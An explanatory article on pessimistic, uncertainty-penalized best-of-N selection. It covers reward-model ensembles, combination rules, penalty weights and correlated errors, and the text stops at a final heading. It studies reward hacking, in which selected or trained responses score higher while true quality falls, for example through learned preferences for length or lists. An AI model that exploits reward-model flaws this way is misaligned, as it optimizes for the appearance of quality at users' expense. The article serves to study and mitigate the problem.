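# Pessimistic and uncertainty-penalized selection among sampled responses

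## Why can the highest-scoring response be the wrong one to choose?

A language model samples its output at random, so its responses to the same question vary in quality. Developers often generate many responses and use a second model to score them and select one. Pessimistic selection is a group of rules for making that choice cautiously. Some of the rules mark down responses whose quality is uncertain, and others limit how strongly the choice can favour responses that the language model rarely produces. These rules exist because taking the highest-scoring response can give worse answers when there are more responses to choose from.

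The language model that generates the candidates is called the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here each action is a whole response. A response's true reward measures how well it gives the user what they want. For a maths problem, that might be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a chat assistant, it might be how much people would like the reply. The true reward isn't available when choosing a response, so developers train a reward model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number to use in its place.

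The usual training data are comparisons: a person sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, sets out the standard recipe. Training adjusts the scores until the gap between two responses predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

probability that people prefer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of y − score of y′))

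Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that about 88% of people prefer the higher-scoring response.

Best-of-N is the simplest way to use a reward model. It samples N responses from the base policy, scores each and returns the one with the highest score. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the method needs no further training and works with almost any language model, but that a flawed reward model can make the results worse. If the scores were the true rewards, a larger N could never hurt, because an extra candidate cannot lower the maximum, but learned scores don't guarantee this.

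### The maximum of noisy scores

Suppose ten responses are equally good, and the reward model scores each with a normally distributed random error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 1.5 on average. With 100 responses, it is too high by about 2.5, and with 1,000, by about 3.2. In general, a response gets the highest score partly because it is good and partly because its error is positive, and that error tends to be larger when there are more candidates.

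In that example the overestimate does no harm, since every choice is equally good. It does harm when some scores are noisier than others, because a mediocre response with a very unreliable score is then more likely to get the highest score than a good response with an accurate one.

A larger N also changes which responses the outcome depends on. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show how in *Whether or Where?*. Suppose everything the base policy might write for a prompt is ranked by score, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The rank u of the winner among N samples has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. At N = 512, half of all winners come from the top 0.14%. When N is this large, the reward model's accuracy on the bottom 99% of responses hardly affects the outcome.

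Reward models are trained mostly on comparisons between ordinary responses, so their training includes few unusual ones. If one response in a thousand had an odd feature that the reward model badly overrated, the flaw would barely change the model's average error. But best-of-n would select such a response whenever it was sampled, and the chance of sampling at least one is about 1% with 10 samples and 63% with 1,000.

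Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, describe a word problem about two people's laundry for which the response a reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong. The response works through four numbered steps but halves the wrong person's laundry in the third, so it gets 50 pounds instead of 100. On a different problem, a short, correct response ranked 976th out of 1,000. The reward model had apparently learned to favor long, detailed working, which is often a sign of quality.

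### When true reward falls

Overoptimization, which many papers call reward hacking, is a fall in true reward while the reward model's score keeps rising. Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. As the number of sampled responses, N, grew, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the same reward model, accuracy on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) plots the selected response's score and accuracy for several base policies on GSM8K, and the score keeps rising as accuracy falls.

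Errors in a reward model do not always lead to a bad choice, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same amount to every true reward. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so best-of-N still picks the response with the highest true reward. The harm depends on how the errors relate to the responses that selection favours.

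Gui and colleagues work this out for several kinds of error, assuming that true reward has an upper and a lower limit:

- If the errors follow a bell curve and have nothing to do with quality, true reward never falls as N grows.
- If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones turn up too often for a bell curve, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality. The selected response drifts back to being an average one.
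- If the errors are largest for bad responses, even bell-curve errors can make best-of-N worse than picking at random.

That last possibility looks like the realistic one for problems with right and wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. At small N the average scores decide the contest, and at large N the spreads do. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, accuracy rises and then falls, and for bell-curve scores the incorrect side catches up at roughly

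N ≈ exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

The crossover point is very sensitive to its inputs. If the averages differ by 1, it comes at N ≈ 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at about 3,000 when they differ by 0.25. Two reward models that look much alike could therefore behave quite differently at N = 100. Yano and colleagues also applied six highly ranked reward models to a dataset with 10,000 responses per problem. Correct responses had the higher average score, but incorrect ones often had the larger variance.

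Gui and colleagues checked for the decline in 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five public tasks. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six combinations, all in code generation. In the worst of these, choosing by score was 17 percentage points less accurate than choosing at random. Overoptimization therefore seems to be real and occasionally severe. The pools held only 32 responses per prompt, so the test would not have detected a decline that begins only in larger pools.

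### Ignorance and disagreement

If unreliable scores cause the problem, the natural remedy is to identify them and trust them less. But a score can be uncertain for two different reasons, and only one of them is a reason to expect an error.

A reward model's score for a response can be uncertain for two reasons. The model may have had too little training data resembling the response, in which case more comparisons would improve its estimate. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty. The people whose judgement the model predicts may also disagree. If half of them like a blunt reply and half dislike it, collecting more ratings won't remove the disagreement. This is called aleatoric uncertainty.

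Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, used simulated dice to separate uncertainty caused by ignorance from uncertainty caused by randomness. A language model acting as judge read informative and uninformative descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how each die would fall. A statistical model then combined those predictions with up to ten observed rolls per die, which stood in for human labels. As rolls were added, the estimate of ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the estimate of the dice's randomness stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true figure of 0.892.

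Pessimistic selection is meant to correct for a reward model's ignorance, which can let a bad response win because its score is too high by chance. If the model has correctly learned that people split evenly over a reply, its estimate of the average verdict is right and needs no correction. A developer might still prefer to avoid divisive replies, but that is a view about which outcomes are desirable. Some methods penalize both ignorance and disagreement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the spread among learned estimates and the spread among human ratings to compute one adjusted score, assuming that uncertainty limits how wrong the reward can be.

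### Choosing by a low estimate

Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from a fixed set of records, such as old medical data, without trying anything new. A program that can experiment benefits from optimism about uncertain options because trying them produces information. An offline program gets no such benefit, so the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that pessimistic methods lower their estimates where data are thin, even though they will pass over some good options as a result.

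*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the option with the highest observed average is the wrong choice. One option always gives a reward of 1/2. Each of the others gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so its true average is 1/4. The data contain many trials of the safe option and perhaps only one of each risky option. Any risky option that gave a reward on its only trial has an observed average of 1, so it ranks above the safe option. With ten risky options tried once each, there is a 94% chance that this happens at least once. The remedy is to subtract from each average a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials.

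Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, traced the same failure to what they call spurious correlation. The data that produce the errors also determine the choice, so the choice tends to favour options whose value the data overestimate. They too subtract a penalty, and note that it is the bonus used to encourage exploration with its sign flipped.

In response selection, the options are the candidate responses and the fixed records are the human comparisons behind the reward model. The general rule is to return the response with the highest value of

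pessimistic score = estimated reward − c × uncertainty

The amount subtracted is the uncertainty penalty, and c, which is zero or more, sets its weight. Setting c = 0 gives back best-of-N.

Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 0.9 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and response B has 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Best-of-N picks A. The pessimistic rule subtracts c times the uncertainty, so with c = 1, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.7, and the rule picks B. It prefers B whenever c is above 0.25. If the two uncertainties were equal, no value of c would change the order, so an uncertainty estimate that is roughly the same for every candidate doesn't help choose between them, even if it is accurate.

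The pessimistic rule may of course be wrong about A. What it offers is a limit on the loss. Let c = 1, and suppose that no candidate's true reward differs from its estimate by more than the stated uncertainty. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The chosen response's true reward is at least its pessimistic score.
2. That score is at least the pessimistic score of the best candidate, or the rule would have chosen the best candidate instead.
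3. The best candidate's pessimistic score is at least its true reward minus twice its uncertainty.

Pessimistic selection loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best candidate, however unreliable the other scores are. Jin and colleagues prove a version of this bound for whole sequences of decisions. For best-of-N, the bound also includes the uncertainty about the response it selects, which can be large when there are many candidates. If true rewards in the example cannot exceed 1, choosing B loses at most 0.3 (if A is worth 1 and B 0.7), while choosing A can lose 0.5 (if A is worth 0.4 and B 0.9).

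Penalizing uncertainty depends on accurate estimates of it. In the example with the paying options, the penalty comes from counting trials. A reward model rarely scores the same response twice, so its uncertainty has to be estimated another way, such as by measuring how much several reward models trained for the same task disagree.

### Lowering scores or limiting movement

Selection rules can also be pessimistic without estimating the uncertainty of any particular response. Jin and colleagues divided earlier offline methods into those that lower the estimated value of poorly covered actions and those that keep the policy away from such actions. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction for response selection, between applying pessimism to the reward and applying it to the distribution.

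Reward-level rules lower individual scores, while distribution-level rules keep the scores unchanged and limit how far the distribution of selected responses may move from the base policy. The limit is there because a reward model may be accurate on average over the base policy's responses and still badly wrong about rare ones. A rule that selects responses at roughly their original frequencies keeps most of the benefit of that average accuracy. Keeping N small is a crude way to do this, since best-of-N can never make a response more than N times as likely as it was under the base policy. Huang and colleagues use a more refined limit based on the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. How much such a rule can gain depends on coverage, which is roughly how readily the base policy produces good responses.

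Yu and colleagues object that a limit of this kind treats all unusual responses alike, so it also restricts unusually good ones. A penalty on individual scores could in principle avoid this, if the uncertainty estimate can distinguish merely unusual responses from those the reward model has scored inaccurately.

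## How do reward model ensembles penalize uncertain scores?

Some methods estimate a score's uncertainty from inside a single reward model. An older and simpler approach is to train several reward models for the same task, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores differ. The models usually learn from the same data and differ only in their random seed, a number that sets the starting values of the untrained parameters and the order of the training examples.

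Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to give similar scores to responses like those in their training data. The data constrain scores for unfamiliar responses less, so random differences in training make those scores vary more. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes to score summaries of Reddit posts. At every size, the standard deviation of accuracy on held-out comparisons was less than one percentage point. But when two models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed each selected the best of 16 summaries, their selections differed 30% to 43% of the time, depending on model size. The spread of an ensemble's scores is therefore a rough measure of uncertainty, though it doesn't reveal errors that all the members share.

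### Four ways to combine the scores

Selection needs one number per response, so the members' scores have to become a single score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the first three of these rules, and Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the fourth:

- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Minimum, or worst case: the lowest score.
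- Variance rule: the mean minus c times the variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.
- Standard-deviation rule: the mean minus c times the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

The last two rules are the general pessimistic rule with disagreement between reward models used as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose five reward models give response X the scores 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and give response Y the scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. With c = 0.5, the rules give the following results.

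| Rule | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 1.0 | X |
| Minimum | −1 | 0.9 | Y |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.68 | 0.998 | Y |
| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.97 | Y |

The scores don't show whether the dissenting model is right about X. Choosing Y loses about 1 point of reward if the other four are right and gains about 2 if the dissenter is right, so Y is the better choice if the dissenter has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Taking the mean weights all five models equally, which in effect gives the dissenter a one-in-five chance.

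The best reason to give extra weight to the reward model that gives a top-ranked response a low score is that selection favours scores that are too high. This makes the response's high scores more suspect than its low one. Equal weights would be reasonable for a response picked at random.

The mean partly protects against a single faulty model, because each member's score counts for only a fifth of the total, but a large enough error can still raise it substantially. If four models score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it at 6, the mean is 2, well above Y, while the minimum is 1. Using the minimum also leaves no weight to set, and Coste and colleagues point out that it protects against overestimates as long as at least one member does not overestimate.

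Using the minimum score is simple, but one model's mistaken low score can cause a good response to be rejected. Adding models to get a better estimate also makes the rule harsher. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten about 1.5.

### Setting the penalty weight

Suppose all five models' scores were divided by ten. X would then score 0.2 four times and −0.1 once, and Y would score about 0.1 each time. With c still at 0.5, the variance rule gives X 0.133 and Y 0.100, so it switches to X. The standard-deviation rule gives X 0.080 and Y 0.097, so it still selects Y.

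Dividing every score by ten also divides the mean and standard deviation by ten, but it divides the variance by a hundred. The variance rule therefore prefers Y when c is above about 0.28 on the original scale, but c must be above about 2.8 on the smaller scale. The standard-deviation rule prefers Y when c is above about 0.35 on either scale.

A value of c for the variance rule therefore means little unless the scale of the scores is known, and that scale can change for reasons unrelated to the responses, such as label noise. If a quarter of the training labels are wrong at random, even an obvious preference shows up in only 75% of comparisons. A reward model that matches this rate scores the two responses 1.1 apart, whereas with clean labels the gap could be far larger. The same c would then penalize uncertainty less in the model trained on noisy labels, where a developer would presumably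 want a stronger penalty.

The two rules are easy to mix up. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty in Coste and colleagues' method as proportional to the standard deviation, but the original formula uses the variance. Anyone who copies a weight from one paper to another needs to check which rule it belongs to.

The usual remedy is to standardize first. Yu and colleagues rescale both the scores and the uncertainty estimates to unit variance on a separate set of responses, so that c is the weight of the uncertainty relative to the score. Standardizing also matters when the members of an ensemble use different scales, because a model whose scores are spread twice as widely has twice the influence on the mean. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026)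 deals with this by standardizing each of its five models' scores separately before applying the variance rule with c = 1.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a more principled way to think about c. They show that the mean, the minimum and the variance rule are all versions of one formula:

cautious score = −t × ln( average of e^(−score / t) )

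The formula can be understood through an adversary who shifts weight from the ensemble's high scores to its low ones, subject to a penalty proportional to t. It gives the lowest sum of average score and penalty that the adversary can reach. When t is very large, the penalty prevents any shift and the result is the mean. As t approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. In between, if the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces exactly to the variance rule with c = 1/(2t). Because t is measured in the same units as the scores, c has to grow when the scores shrink.

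The variance rule is only an approximation for scores that do not follow a bell curve, and it can be a bad one when c is large. At c = 2 it gives X a score of −1.48, which is lower than any of the five models gave, while the full formula gives −0.60. At c = 0.5 the variance rule's score is too high, at 0.68 compared with 0.43 from the full formula, because X's scores are lopsided. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, since a handful of scores provides very little information about the finer shape of a distribution.

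A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% of the true value. About one response in a hundred will have an estimated variance below 8% of the true value because its five scores happened to fall close together. In a pool of 1,000, that is about ten responses, and a penalty on disagreement will tend to favour them. The penalty is therefore subject to the same kind of selection error it is meant to prevent, although a larger ensemble reduces it.

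In reinforcement learning, Hahami and colleagues suggest taking t from the weight that training already places on staying close to the starting policy. Best-of-N has no such weight, so the practical approach is to standardize the scores and then try several values of c on prompts for which the true reward is known.

### Scores that shift from prompt to prompt

Scores from reward models trained on comparisons are also ambiguous, because training uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would not change the model's predicted preferences or its training loss. Each member of an ensemble can therefore end up with a different constant added to its scores for each prompt.

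A constant does not change a single model's ranking, and the mean is safe too, since it adds the average of the constants to every candidate. The cautious rules are not safe. Suppose the first of the five models in the example happens to score everything 10 points lower on this prompt. X now has the scores −8, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and Y has −9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. No model has changed its mind about which response is better, and the mean still favours X by 0.4. But all three cautious rules switch from Y to X:

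| Rule | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −8 | −9 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −8.12 | −9.00 |
| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | −2.54 | −3.00 |

The minimum now comes from the first model for both responses, so the other four don't affect it. Some ensembles use the median to limit the effect of outliers, but if the constants are far enough apart, the median always comes from the model with the middle constant. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that minima and medians are meaningless under these conditions.

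The error in the variance is less obvious. Most of the variance now comes from the shift, which affects both responses. But the first model scores X a point above Y, which brings its score for X closer to the other models' scores, so the models appear to disagree less about X than about Y.

Standardizing each model's scores over many prompts does not solve this, because the constant changes from prompt to prompt. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) formally split the expected disagreement into a part from errors about particular responses and a part from these prompt-level shifts, and show that ordinary calibration can leave the second part in place.

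Eisenstein and colleagues remove the ambiguity during training. For each pair of responses, they add a penalty proportional to the square of the two scores' sum. If the preferred response should score 2 points higher than the other, scores of 101 and 99 fit the comparison as well as 1 and −1 do, but the first pair sums to 200 and the second to zero. Adding a constant to both scores changes their sum but not the gap between them, and the original training objective depends only on the gap, so a small penalty weight is enough (they used 0.01). Each member's scores then centre near zero for each prompt, which makes them comparable across the ensemble.

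A developer who cannot retrain the models can get much the same effect at selection time by subtracting each model's average score over the N candidates from each of its scores. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually accurate, don't have the problem.

### The founding experiment

Coste and colleagues ran the first study of whether ensembles prevent overoptimization when developers tune language models to human feedback. Their base policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of small open models. Their main ensemble had five 44-million-parameter reward models, trained on identical data with different random seeds.

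In place of human judges, the researchers used a much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the true reward. The base policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the large model labeled which was better. The small models were trained on these labels either unchanged or with 25% flipped at random, to imitate how often human annotators disagree. The researchers then applied best-of-N to 1,000 prompts with up to 12,500 samples each.

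With clean labels, all three combination rules ended with a true reward about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. With flipped labels, the gain was about 75%, but true reward under the mean peaked and then declined. The minimum and the variance rule with c = 0.5 showed no overoptimization with either clean or flipped labels, even at 12,500 samples. Most reasonable values of c worked about as well, and a fifth model added little to an ensemble of four.

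A percentage gain in a reward model's score is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale's zero lies. The paper also gives win rates, which make the advantage of the cautious rules look much smaller. At 12,500 samples with noisy labels, the mean beat single reward models in 57.8% of comparisons, the minimum in 58.3% and the variance rule in 58.2%. With even smaller reward models, of 7 million parameters, the variance rule won 61.3% and the mean 57.7%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance rule won 73.8% and the mean 72.3%. Most of the improvement over a single model seems to come from having five models, and the penalty adds between half a percentage point and four points.

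Part of the benefit is that the developer doesn't have to guess which reward model to trust. Some of the five led to overoptimization when used alone and others did not, and their loss on held-out data didn't predict which ones would. The model with the highest loss was among those that did not lead to overoptimization.

There is also some evidence that the penalty works as intended. When Coste and colleagues used the noisy ensemble to train the policy by reinforcement learning, the variance among the five models grew about 2.5 times under the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance rule. Training with the mean therefore drifted towards responses on which the models disagreed.

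The researchers note that overoptimization was hard to observe in best-of-N without label noise, so the result with clean labels is only weak evidence that the cautious rules prevent it. The evidence for these rules comes mainly from the noisy condition, where a separate run with 35% of labels flipped gave similar results.

Using a large model as the true reward made an experiment of this size possible, since people could not have judged 12.5 million responses. It also made the errors measurable. The same model supplied the training labels and scored the outcome, so any gap between its scores and the small models' scores was an error in the small models. The experiment can therefore show whether a selection rule protects against errors in learning a known target.

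The experiment can't show that people would prefer the selected responses. If the large model overrates long or confident answers, the small models learn to do the same, and selecting those answers is scored as a success. Random label flips are also milder than human error because they have no pattern for a reward model to learn. People tend to make some mistakes consistently, such as preferring an answer that flatters them.

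### How the result has held up

Eisenstein and colleagues ran a similar comparison later in 2023 with preferences from real annotators. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged the responses, and the win rate was the share of prompts on which the selected response beat an ordinary sample from the base policy. These are the results for ensembles of five of their largest reward models (3 billion parameters), which differed only in fine-tuning seed, with c = 1 in the standard-deviation rule.

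| Rule | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Mean − standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |

Every ensemble beat the single model, but on assistant replies the cautious rules lost more than half of the mean's advantage over the single model. They did slightly better than the mean only on summaries judged by small reward models, which fits the idea that a penalty helps most when the individual scores are poor.

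More recently, Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models on GSM8K, where checking the final answer gives the true reward. The ensemble chose from 32 responses to each of 120 test problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct response for 12 problems. Using the minimum or an uncertainty penalty gave 13 each, and the best single model gave 9. A perfect selector would have gotten 44. A difference of one problem is no evidence either way, and the base policy solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from penalizing uncertainty. Using all five models did raise accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model.

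There is a theoretical reason the mean is hard to beat. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a policy tuned to the average of n reward models approaches the ideal true reward at a rate of 1/√n, so four times as many models would halve the shortfall. Averaging reduces the errors themselves, while a penalty only steers selection away from responses where they may be large. A penalty may therefore add little once the scores have been averaged.

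These results don't contradict the original experiment, because a penalty that makes no difference at the 32 or 64 samples used in the later tests could still matter at the original 12,500. But few developers sample that many responses to one prompt. At the numbers they are more likely to use, the evidence supports using an ensemble but gives little reason for or against penalizing its disagreements.

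Other recent work doesn't settle the matter. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for choosing and ordering lists of recommended items, scores candidates by the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Its tests compare the penalized ensemble with a single model, so they can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of averaging. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) calibrates each ensemble member's weight instead of using a penalty, which reduced reward hacking on maths problems and questions about images.

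Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that ensemble penalties also lower the scores of familiar responses, which the reward model can score accurately, and so may steer training away from the best of them. The same could happen in best-of-N, particularly with small ensembles, whose members' scores will sometimes differ by chance even on ordinary responses.

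A more practical objection is that ensembles need more computation. Running five reward models takes five times as much as running one, so the fair comparison is with a single larger model. Eisenstein and colleagues did not set out to make that comparison, but their results allow it. On summaries, averaging five models of 220 million parameters gave a win rate of 70.0%, while one model of 770 million gave 79.2%. Five models of 770 million gave 81.4%, and one of 3 billion gave 85.3%. On assistant replies, the single larger model also won both comparisons, by 1.8 points and 0.3 points. In all four comparisons, the single model had fewer parameters than the ensemble had in total. Coste and colleagues argue in defense of ensembles that a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model to start from, which may not be available, and that in their experiments an ensemble still helped after they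 had made the reward models bigger.

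## What if every model in the ensemble makes the same mistake?

Disagreement between reward models can reveal an error only if some of them don't make it. Suppose we add a bad response, Z, to X and Y from the earlier example, and all five reward models score it at 2.5. The variance is zero, so there is nothing to penalize, and every combination rule gives Z a score of 2.5. X and Y score lower under every rule, so Z wins. The cautious rules widen Z's lead over X, from 1.1 points under the mean to 3.5 under the minimum, because they lower X's score for disagreement but leave Z's unchanged.

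Combining the scores in a cleverer way would not help. The scores would be identical whether Z deserves its 2.5 or is worthless and all five models are wrong by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that nobody can use the models' scores to identify an error that all the models share without outside evidence of quality or some further assumption.

### What correlation costs

Most ensembles fall somewhere between unrelated errors and identical ones. Suppose J reward models have errors with the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If the scores have no prompt-level shifts, two formulas in Afrin and Shihab's paper describe the ensemble:

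variance of the mean score's error = σ² × (1/J + (1 − 1/J) × ρ)

expected variance among the scores = σ² × (1 − 1/J) × (1 − ρ)

These always add up to σ². With five models and σ² = 1, they give:

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Variance among the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A more correlated ensemble therefore looks more certain even though its average is less accurate. Disagreement can still identify responses that some members have scored wrongly, but low overall disagreement is not evidence that the scores are reliable.

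Averaging J models whose errors have correlation ρ is as accurate as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are as accurate as 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is more accurate than two independent ones. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* derives a similar ceiling for an ensemble's accuracy, which levels off below 100% however many correlated models are added.

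Selection exploits whatever error is left after averaging. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally good responses, averaging five models with independent errors would cut the winner's overestimate from 3.2 to 1.4. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging five would cut it only to 2.5, and adding more such models could not bring it below 2.3.

### Five pretraining runs

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, which developers then fine-tune on human comparisons of responses. If all the reward models in an ensemble start from the same pretrained model, they may make the same mistakes.

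Gleave and Irving (2022) ran into this problem early, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Their reward models differed in the starting values of the final layer and in which comparisons they were trained on. The ensemble's estimates of its epistemic uncertainty were only weakly related to its errors, and Gleave and Irving suggested training several language models instead.

Eisenstein and colleagues tried that in 2023 with T5, a family of Google language models small by today's standards. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies from scratch, each with a different seed that set its starting parameters and the sample of text it learned from. They then fine-tuned every copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were judging Reddit summaries, judging an assistant's replies and checking whether a summary was consistent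 with its source.

On familiar data, the 25 models were nearly interchangeable for every task and size. But when picking the best of 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time (55% to 61% for summaries and 56% to 59% for replies). Models that shared a pretraining run disagreed less often, at most about 43% of the time for summaries and 45% for replies.

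The experiment also shows how well one reward model detects another's errors. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, its choices received an average score of 2.88 from the model itself, 2.63 from other models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models from different runs. Models that shared its pretraining therefore detected less than half as much overestimation as models that didn't, and less than a third as much at the two smaller model sizes. These comparisons miss any errors common to all 25 models.

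### Which seed to vary

The researchers compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share a pretrained model and differ only in their fine-tuning seed, while each member of a pretraining ensemble comes from a different pretraining run. These are the win rates when each ensemble selected by its mean score, from 64 summaries or 32 replies:

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
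|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Replies, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

On summaries, varying the pretraining seed at least doubled the gain over a single model. The improvement on replies was smaller.

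The larger T5 model that judged these comparisons was trained on the same human preferences, so it could have shared the smaller models' mistakes. The researchers therefore repeated the test for the largest ensembles with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen the preference data. Pretraining ensembles again did significantly better on summaries at N = 64, but the differences between kinds of ensemble were not significant on replies at N = 32. Single models were significantly worse on both tasks. The evidence for using an ensemble is therefore stronger than the evidence for pretraining each member separately.

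The minimum was the worst combination rule overall. In the largest pretraining ensembles, it had the lowest win rate on both tasks, at 88.3% for summaries and 79.2% for replies. But on summaries, that was higher than the win rate of any rule with a fine-tuning ensemble of the same size, so varying the pretraining seed mattered more than the choice of rule.

Fine-tuning ensembles always did worse than a single larger model, but separately pretrained ensembles sometimes did better. An ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models nearly matched a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries (85.0% against 85.3%) and beat it on replies (79.2% against 77.9%). Ensembles of the smallest models still did worse than a single 770-million-parameter model. Few developers would pretrain five language models for this benefit, but Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of theirs.

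### Errors that survived

Even the members of pretraining ensembles shared errors, which became obvious in reinforcement learning, where the policy is repeatedly adjusted towards responses that score well. Assistants trained this way began to answer in lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the preference data were lists, but after training with three of the five reward models, or with the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistants' replies were. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors.

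The researchers looked for these habits only after reinforcement learning, which can make a rare kind of response common. Best-of-N chooses only among responses the base policy already writes, so shared errors should do less damage there, but they could still affect the choice. If 8% of a base policy's replies are lists, 93% of pools of 32 replies will contain at least one list, and an ensemble that overrates lists will tend to pick it.

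Changing the seed doesn't remove these shared errors because the models learn them from the training data. If people choose the longer of two responses slightly more often than not, length helps predict their choices, and every model trained on those choices can learn to use it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of reward models and language-model judges, found an 89.5% preference for structured responses and a 60.1% preference for wordy ones. It traced such biases to features of the data used to train popular reward models. In *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models at large scale, the models quickly learned to predict people's choices when they had preferred the longer response, but learned much more slowly when they had preferred the shorter one. Reliance on style fell as the models and datasets grew, which suggests that scale helps reduce this error even though adding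 seeds doesn't.

Selection can then turn a slight preference into a large one. Suppose each of five reward models has learned to add about 1 point per 100 words, and this amount has a standard deviation of 0.1 points across the models. A response that is 1,000 words too long gains 10 points, while the standard deviation of its scores rises by only 1. The standard-deviation rule with c = 1 removes a tenth of the gain, and c would have to exceed 10 to stop the rule from favouring length. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their experiment, with all the models extrapolating in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

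### Why simulated labels looked better

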